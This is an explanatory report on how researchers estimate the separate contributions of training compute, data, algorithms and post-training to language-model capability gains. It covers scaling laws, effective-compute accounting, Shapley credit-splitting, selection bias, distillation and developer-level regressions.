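# What drives AI capability gains: causal evidence on compute, data, algorithms and post-training

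## Compute, data, algorithms and post-training, and why their effects are hard to separate

Large language models are AI systems that first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and work through problems in mathematics and science. The models have improved very quickly since 2020, for four main reasons. Developers use more computing power ("compute") for training, gather more and better data, find better algorithms (changes to a model's architecture and to the way it learns), and do more post-training, which is the training that follows the first long run on text. A new model usually brings changes in all four at once, so researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. Forecasters who credit compute will expect progress to slow when chips run short, and regulators who credit it will write rules around the size of the training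 run.

In pre-training, the first long training run, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human preferences or, for mathematics and code, on a check of the answer.

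All of these inputs have grown. According to the same report, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year and training datasets by a factor of 2.5, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. In the report's assessment, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used.

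The categories partly overlap. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models with too many parameters and training them on too little text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculate that correcting this ratio cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 2 to 4. That saving could be counted under either algorithms or data. The term "software progress" avoids this ambiguity because it covers any change in algorithms or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. "Algorithmic progress" strictly means the part that comes from architecture, optimizer and training method, but many papers use it for the whole.

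Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", makes these categories even harder to separate. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in its newsletter that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Analysts normally count only the student's compute, so distillation looks like an efficiency gain of thirtyfold or more. But the student could not exist without the teacher, so distillation is much better at spreading capabilities than at extending them.

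### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pre-training a simple approximation works well:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to calculate the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The formula leaves out post-training.

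The usual yardstick for pre-training is loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, or 2.08, and its perplexity, the same quantity on another scale, is 8. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, parameters and data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann's team:

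L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms are the penalties for finite model size and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If α and β were both 0.3, doubling N and D together, which quadruples compute, would shrink each penalty by 19%. The next quadrupling would again remove 19% of what remained, so each step takes four times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less.

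A curve of this kind, fitted to runs that share one recipe, can be used to estimate the causal effect of giving that recipe ten times the compute, but not what a different recipe would achieve. It also covers only pre-training, and pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), so the curve can miss large differences in capability. In figures released by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

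### Effective compute and the division of credit

Researchers compare better software with more compute using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. Ho and colleagues cite an example from 2020, in which a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, matched an older translation network with 61 times less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 61. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes such a gain as either less compute for the same capability or more capability for the same compute. Multiplying training compute by the gain gives effective compute.

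If model B uses 4 times the compute of model A and its software is 3 times as efficient, B has 12 times A's effective compute. Because the factors multiply, analysts divide the credit using logarithms. Compute gets ln 4 / ln 12, or 56%, and software gets ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%.

This division assumes that the new software is 3 times as efficient at every scale, so on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, the new method's line would run parallel to the old one. Suppose instead that the improvement has no effect at A's scale and triples efficiency only at B's. The table gives effective compute, with model A set to 1.

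| | A's compute | B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1 | 4 |
| New software, same gain at every scale | 3 | 12 |
| New software, gain only at the larger scale | 1 | 12 |

In the last row, the credit depends on the order of the changes, even though models A and B are the same either way. If the compute is added first, it gives a factor of 4 and the software then gives a factor of 3, so compute gets 56% of the credit and software 44%, as before. If the software is added first, it gives no gain, and the compute then gives the whole factor of 12 and gets 100% of the credit.

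Scale-dependent gains are plausible, and ablation experiments have found them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design, where only part of the network works on each token, might multiply efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of how much an invention improved efficiency therefore has to specify the amount of compute.

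Shapley decomposition handles the problem of order by calculating each cause's contribution under every possible order of changes and taking the mean. In the scale-dependent case, software gets 22%, the average of 44% and 0%, and compute gets 78%. The method is fair in a precise sense, but it is still a convention for sharing credit. Ho and colleagues apply it to language models from 2012 onwards. They attribute 81% of the improvement in predicted performance between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models and datasets, and 19% to more efficient use of both. Yet when they extrapolate growth rates over 2014 to 2023, they get a million-fold rise in compute and a 22,000-fold gain from software, which gives compute only 58% on a logarithmic scale. The two results cover somewhat different periods and also divide different quantities. The Shapley figures split a fall in perplexity, while the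 others split orders of magnitude of effective compute.

Economists divide growth in a related way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out the formula:

software growth = (capability growth ÷ elasticity) − compute growth

The elasticity is the percentage by which capability rises when compute rises 1% and software stays fixed. If capability doubles twice in a year and each doubling of compute produces half a doubling of capability, effective compute must have doubled four times. If actual compute doubled twice, software supplied the other two doublings, a factor of 4. With an elasticity of two thirds instead of a half, software's factor would be only 2. Software's contribution is estimated as whatever remains after the subtraction, so the estimate includes every error in the other terms. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) compares this remainder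 to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labour leave unexplained, and counts users' growing skill with the models as part of it.

A share of variance, which many regressions report, is even further from a causal effect. In a hypothetical case, a tenfold rise in compute and a tenfold gain in software each add exactly 10 points to a model's score. If compute has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude across the sample, software has one of half an order, and the two are uncorrelated, compute accounts for 94% of the variance in scores. Among frontier models alone, where the standard deviation is a quarter of an order for compute and still half an order for software, compute's share falls to 20%, even though ten times the compute still adds 10 points. When the inputs are correlated, part of the variance cannot be assigned to either one. With equal spreads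 and a correlation of 0.9, that part is 47%.

### The causal question and the obstacles to answering it

All these figures depend on what capability would have been if one input had stayed fixed while the others changed as they did. In the scale-dependent example, model B would have had an effective compute of 1 instead of 12 without its extra compute, and 4 without its new software. Measured in logarithms, removing the extra compute eliminates 100% of the gain and removing the new software eliminates 44%. These percentages need not add up to 100 because the effect of each input depends on the other.

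Researchers must also specify what they hold fixed. Epoch AI's example of scaling up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time holds software constant and changes the scale of a single training run. A broader version would freeze a developer's whole stock of chips, including those its researchers use to test ideas. Algorithms would then have improved more slowly too, so compute would look more important.

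Nobody observes these alternative histories, and data on released models are a poor substitute for several reasons.

The inputs to capability rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose capability depends on the logarithm of compute, with weight a, and on the calendar date, with weight b, where the date stands in for better software. If the logarithm of compute grows by exactly g each year, capability rises by a × g + b a year. Observed capabilities then determine only this sum, so a larger role for compute and a smaller role for software would fit equally well. Only models off the trend, such as a small model released late, can separate a from b, and there are few of them. Ho and colleagues list the correlation between compute and date among the limits of their estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that steady growth in compute may drive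 much of the progress that earlier work attributed to the passage of time.

Developers also choose their inputs. A company whose new method scales well has a reason to do a larger training run, and an outsider who sees only the large run will attribute the method's effect to compute. A company with an efficient method might instead spend less on compute. This selection bias can push estimates of compute's effect up or down.

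Secrecy also makes these effects hard to separate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the Claude models and that most of those released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If an analyst believes that a model used 3 times as much compute as it did, the analyst will understate its compute-equivalent gain from software by a factor of 3. If the overestimate has grown over the years, the estimated rate of software progress will also be too low. For post-training, there is hardly any public compute data.

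Finally, benchmarks become less able to show progress as scores approach their ceiling. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that covers school, university and professional subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The ceiling is about 93%, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A later model that closed half the remaining distance would gain only 1.4 points, and judged by that gain alone, its extra compute or better data would seem to have had almost no effect. Researchers get around this by combining many tests into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does, or by measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. Developers can also tune models to the tests, which makes progress look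 faster than it is. Loss has no such ceiling, but it is a poor way to compare models trained on different data. For that reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares its models on benchmarks instead.

### Research designs and what each one assumes

In a **randomized experiment**, chance decides who receives a treatment, so the treated and untreated groups differ on average only in the treatment. The design also assumes that treating one unit does not affect another. Researchers cannot randomly assign large and small budgets to frontier AI companies, and if they could, the companies would still violate this assumption by copying one another.

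An **ablation** removes or reverts one component of a training recipe and measures what changes. This is a true experiment, on models instead of companies. The comparison is fair only if the researcher has tuned the old version as carefully as the new one, and it applies to frontier models only if the results hold at their scale. Patel and Han combined recipes and datasets from different years and trained models on them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is ten million times less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

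A **natural experiment** is an outside event that changes one cause for some developers but not others, such as an export rule that cuts off one country's access to advanced chips. Estimating the cause's effect this way assumes that whether a developer was affected is unrelated to how fast it would have improved anyway. This assumption needs to be justified for export rules, because governments tend to aim them at rivals who are catching up.

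An **instrument** is a variable that shifts one cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a factory accident halves the compute of some developers, and their next models score 5 points lower than they would have. Dividing the fall in score by the fall in compute gives 5 points per doubling. But if the shortage also kept researchers from running experiments that would have improved their algorithms, the 5 points include the effect of worse algorithms as well as that of a smaller training run.

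**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. If unaffected developers gain 18 points over a period and affected developers gain 10, the estimated effect is a loss of 8 points. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have gained equally without the event. Distillation can bias it. If affected developers train on the outputs of unaffected developers' models, they recover part of the loss, and the estimate understates the effect of compute alone.

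A **trend break** is a date at which the level or slope of a capability series changes. Analysts look for one by fitting a line with a kink and comparing it with alternatives. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares such a line with a straight one and several smooth curves, because steady acceleration can look like a kink when there are few data points. Attributing a break to a particular cause means assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at that time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find a clear break in OpenAI's published figures at February 2026, after which the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The date alone does not identify the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*,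 observes that OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people credit the later break to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic instead began using large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

A quasi-experiment in the strict sense needs an outside event or rule that stands in for random assignment, and a comparison group that it did not affect. Few studies of AI progress have both. Epoch AI notes that every estimate it charted of the yearly rate of pre-training software progress is observational, meaning that a researcher assembled a set of existing models and inferred the rate from their compute, scores and release dates.

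## Efficiency trends estimated from released models

Researchers estimate the yearly rate of software progress from released models in two ways. They track the least training compute that any model has used to reach a fixed score, or they fit a scaling law that includes release date.

### Following the cheapest model to a fixed score

To use the fixed-score method, a researcher chooses a score and finds the earliest model that reached it. The researcher then adds each later model that reached that score with less compute than any before it, and fits a line through the logarithm of compute against the date. The slope is the rate of progress. If the earliest model took 10²⁴ FLOP and a model released two years later took 10²³, the compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

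Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They retrained published designs from open-source code and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, rather than relying on reported compute. EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images and half the operations per pass, so it took 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law, the doubling of computing hardware's efficiency every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

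Small choices change this estimate considerably. AlexNet's training recipe used 90 passes through the images, but the network came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how fast the newer networks learn, and this alone often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

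The choice of target score matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculates how long the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet takes to halve, this time counting only the model's single best guess. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.7 months for 88%. An old design can reach an easy score with a little more compute, but it might need almost unlimited compute to reach a very hard one, so nearly any new design looks like an enormous reduction in compute when the target is hard.

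The method also measures progress only after some model has reached the score, so it leaves out whatever made the score reachable. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, and Hernandez and Brown think their figure probably understates progress for this reason. Later writers distinguish catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result, from frontier progress, the extra capability that the leading models get from better software. Estimating frontier progress requires comparing today's models with scaled-up versions of old ones that nobody trained. Hernandez and Brown made a rough attempt by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years. The result was a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a calculation they describe as more speculative than the rest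 of their paper.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

A researcher can use every model on the list, and not only the record-setters, by adding the date to a scaling law. Erdil and Besiroglu did this with about a hundred image classifiers. Their estimate of effective compute, in logarithms, is:

effective compute = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One more year adds 0.159 and multiplying compute by 2.7 adds 0.154, so a year of better algorithms had slightly more effect than 2.7 times the compute. After resampling the data to allow for uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu report that effective compute doubled every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or grew 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI summarises their results as giving compute roughly 45% of the credit, algorithms 45% and data 10%. The sample was too small to estimate the full equation reliably,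 so Erdil and Besiroglu had to add a penalty on large coefficients. Without it, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

Ho and colleagues carried the approach over to language models. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann's team and let each penalty shrink by a constant percentage every year:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

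Y is the release date and Y₀ a reference year. The coefficients a and b measure how much the two penalties fall each year with model size and data unchanged. Their preferred version omits the floor E because they could not estimate it well from their data. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the data by e^(b/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so the exponents add. Their point estimates give a sum of 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or about 0.96, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.6 (e^0.96) each year.

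The full analysis covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their perplexity on three standard text datasets. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold yearly gain, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and is the source of the widely quoted figure of three times a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold around the same central estimate.

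Ho and colleagues tested about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score. The ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months. As a check, they also ran the fixed-score method, which gave 6 to 15 months depending on the target model. The overall rate is therefore fairly stable across methods, but the estimates of its components are much less stable. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own, because a higher value of one fits the data about as well as a higher value of the other. Versions in which progress changes the exponents α and β, so that gains depend on scale, also predicted held-out models nearly as well as the preferred version. It is therefore unclear from these data whether "three times a year" holds for small and large training runs alike.

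### Faster estimates from recent models

The 2024 estimate covers pre-training only, and its data end in 2023. Anson Ho, the first author of that study, returned to the question with a new group of co-authors in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses benchmark scores to place models on a single capability scale, the basis of the ECI. They assume that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute under an unchanged recipe and b is the quality of the software. They estimate k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same generation share data and algorithms and differ mainly in compute. The average k is 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculate b for every model and find that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

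Estimating k within families is a sensible way to separate compute from the date, because a family's models come from about the same time. But each family has only four models, and k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. With k from Llama 2 (0.20), the requirement falls 4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1 to 10. With k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), it falls 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 50. Both intervals are too narrow, because they reflect only the uncertainty in the trend of b and treat k as known.

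Aaron Scher got still higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each level's reliability was about 60-fold. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

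Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so almost any competent successor would look much more efficient. Shah recommended separate figures for catching up with such models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from about 60-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah accepted that they had not driven the result. Shah still thought the wide spread of slopes suggested that the method was unreliable, and expected the result to overstate progress because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to use long reasoning. By the end of the exchange, their forecasts for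 the next year were close, at 20-fold for Scher and about 13-fold for Shah.

The concern about the spread is justified. One of Scher's score levels implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. That gap reflects a difference between two companies, but treating it as a trend would imply a 244-million-fold (5¹²) improvement per year.

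| Estimate | Models and method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, fixed score | 1.7× | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, scaling law with date | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, scaling law with date | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, k from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
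| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× across levels |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, regression with date | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI | Language models, fixed score | 16× or 60× | 2–30,000× across levels |

The recent figures are higher partly because they include some of the gains from post-training but little of its compute. Reasoning models also do more of their computation when they are used. In a comparison Scher ran as a check, a small Qwen model used one-eleventh of the training compute of a larger one released seven and a half months earlier and beat it on benchmarks, but it wrote about seven times as much text to do so. Anson Ho estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter that the true rate is about 10-fold a year once all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

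Prices provide a check that doesn't require estimating training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of using such models fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This is close to Ho and colleagues' pre-training estimate, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because developers can use extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run. The price of use can therefore fall while the compute needed for training does not.

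Another large study suggests slower progress on many tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected benchmark results for about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score boundary that only a small, fixed share of models exceed. They fitted the boundary to earlier generations of models and tested it on later ones. If software had raised the score attainable with a given amount of compute, more than that share of later models should have exceeded the boundary. On four of the six tasks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the expected value, while in mathematics the boundary kept advancing. Scores near a benchmark's ceiling could hide some progress, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single rapid rate of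 progress for every capability.

### When developers choose compute in light of their algorithms

The scaling-law method assumes that all developers have equally good software on a given date. Whitfill dropped this assumption and worked out what happens to the estimate. To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, considers only the data term of the scaling law. In logarithms, the true relationship is:

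ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

The new term, ε, is how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the average for that date. Nobody records ε, so researchers fit the equation without it. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes the effect of both to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low.

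Whitfill's formula for the bias can be written as:

bias = −(s + g) × c / (v + c)

Here s is the true yearly rate of software progress (b/β), g is the yearly growth of the logarithm of dataset size, v is the variance of that logarithm around its trend, and c is the covariance of that logarithm with ε. As long as c is greater than −v, the bias has the opposite sign to c, so the estimated rate of progress is too low when algorithm quality and scale are positively correlated and too high when they are negatively correlated.

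Suppose that s is 0.5, g is 1 and v is 4. The estimated rate is 0.2 if c is 1 and 1.0 if c is −1. If developers keep closer to the common trend, so that v is only 2, the same two covariances give estimates of 0 and 2.0. The bias grows as models cluster more closely around the trend, because there is less independent variation in scale to outweigh the selection.

Whitfill argues that the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets probably also have strong engineers and good algorithms, but a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model with a modest amount of data.

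Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample, with the true rate set at 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The bias can therefore be large, but its size depends on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

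Whitfill compares exponents for evidence on the actual bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b divided by β, a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Dividing the logarithmic rate by nine reduces a 2.7-fold gain per year to about 12% a year and lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

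Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and explained it differently. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over most of that range, the curve from Hoffmann's experiments has nearly the same slope as an older scaling law with an exponent of only 0.048. The two diverge clearly only for much smaller or much larger runs, so this sample cannot be used to distinguish them. Leaving out the loss floor E could also contribute to the gap, because the experimental exponent describes how fast the loss above the floor shrinks, and total loss falls more slowly. But when Ho and colleagues added a floor, their exponents barely changed.

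Whitfill's equations also suggest that selection cannot explain the whole gap. The nine-fold correction changes β and leaves b alone, but selection biases both. Whatever the selection, the regression gets the total yearly fall in ln L right, which is b + βg. With the published estimates, that total is 0.036 + 0.040g. If the true β were 0.37, the true b would be 0.036 − 0.33g, which is negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.5-fold growth a year, so software would have had to get worse every year, which is not credible. The nine-fold figure is therefore not a usable correction, though the objection does show that the direction of the bias is unknown and that the published confidence intervals do not account for it.

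Whitfill proposes addressing this with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or with an instrumental variable that shifts compute without affecting algorithms. Comparing models from the same developer would also remove the effect of any lasting differences in quality between developers.

### Compute and the calendar rise together

Even if all developers had equally good algorithms, a model's release date would be a poor measure of its software, because compute has also grown steadily. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats it as an empirical fact that both compute and time horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

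In the Rosetta Stone data, the estimated efficiency trend depends heavily on whether the regression includes the date. Fitting the slope k to all models with a compute estimate, without a term for the date, gives 0.22, and the compute needed for a given capability then falls 2.7-fold a year among the most capable models. This k is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better software. Adding the date to the regression gives a 20-fold fall a year, which implies a k of about 0.12. The models are largely the same in both cases, and the estimates differ because of how much of the rise in capability each regression attributes to compute and how much to the date.

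A time trend can also include gains caused by scale. For example, researchers might invent one new architecture and nothing after it, and its advantage over the old one might double with every tenfold increase in compute. If developers increased compute fivefold a year, the advantage measured at the frontier would grow by 62% a year. Anyone who compared the newest models with the old architecture's scaling law would report steady software progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the first year and the gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

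*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. If compute is fixed, capability eventually stagnates however good the algorithms become. The paper concludes that the usual equation is misspecified, citing experiments that found larger gains at larger scales. A trend measured while compute was growing rapidly may therefore not hold when compute grows more slowly.

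### Distillation and uncounted compute

Compute figures for distilled models are normally understated because analysts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If a teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student that nearly matches it takes 3 × 10²³, the student appears to need 33 times less compute, but this saving disappears when the teacher's compute is included. If the developer trains ten students from the same teacher, each student's share of the teacher's compute is 10²⁴ FLOP and the saving is 7.7-fold.

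The fixed-score method is especially prone to this error because it selects the models with the least recorded compute, and these often include distilled models. Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach the score 3-fold a year, and that over two years the record-setter changes from an ordinary model to a distilled one that needs a further 10 times less compute. The measured fall is then 90-fold in two years, or about 9.5-fold a year, which is roughly triple the rate due to better training methods. Once every record-setter is distilled, the inflation ends unless students come to need even less compute relative to their teachers.

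Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A company that already has access to a strong model's outputs can train the student with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The 33-fold figure therefore fairly describes how quickly others can catch up, but it is a misleading measure of how fast the frontier advances.

The Rosetta Stone researchers excluded distilled models from their main estimate of 6-fold a year. Including them lowered the estimate slightly, to 5-fold. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often do not disclose it and the original sample may have included distilled models. The researchers think that OpenAI's o3, for example, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also trained on synthetic text written by other models, and the compute used to generate that text is usually missing from the estimates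 as well.

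## Comparing developers: how much of the frontier is explained by scale

Comparing models from the same developer removes one source of selection bias. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use this comparison in a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that higher training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Ten months later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains. The two claims disagree partly because they cover different years and kinds of model.

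### A regression with a term for each developer

Mertens and colleagues measure capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. Scores cannot pass 100%, so they convert each score y to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 88% has log-odds of 2. Their equation is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + δ + ν + ε

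The period effect δ has one value for each of three release periods and represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect ν has one value for each company and represents its "secret sauce", meaning methods it keeps to itself, such as its datasets or the stronger models it uses as teachers. The residual ε is whatever remains for the individual model. The estimate of β is 0.789 (standard error 0.192), so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

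The compute-equivalent gain from shared progress is the factor M that satisfies β × log₁₀(M) = δ. For the last period (July 2024 to March 2025), δ is 0.692 relative to the first (October 2022 to September 2023), so M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, somewhat above the 2.7-fold that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. But δ for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last, so on these estimates all the shared progress came between the first and middle periods.

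In the equation, software has the same effect at every scale. When Mertens and colleagues let the slope β differ by period, it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as it would if newer methods worked better in larger runs. The standard error of that rise is 0.19, so the data are consistent with either no change or a large one.

Developer effects convert to compute in the same way. Microsoft's coefficient of 1.407 implies that it is about 60 times as efficient as the small developers in the baseline, and DeepSeek's 0.282 implies that it is 2.3 times as efficient. OpenAI's coefficient of 0.805 implies a factor of about 10, but its standard error is 0.692, so the 95% interval runs from a fifth to about 550 times the baseline's efficiency. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide. The regression is therefore good evidence that some makers of smaller models differ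 in efficiency, but it provides very little evidence about the companies at the frontier.

A developer effect controls only for differences between companies that stay constant over time. If a company always gets twice as much from its compute as its rivals do, the effect accounts for that advantage, and the slope comes from comparing the company's larger models with its smaller ones. The effect does not account for a company's methods improving faster than everyone else's for a year, which happened at least twice if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The selection problem that Whitfill described also remains within a company that times its largest runs to follow its best new methods.

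Compute explains 32% of the variance in scores across the full sample, while the residual for individual models accounts for 47%. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after controlling for developer and release period. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning produce these differences. The sample also contains fewer independent comparisons than its size implies, because 770 of the models derive from 211 base models. Fine-tuned models are recorded with their base model's number of training tokens.

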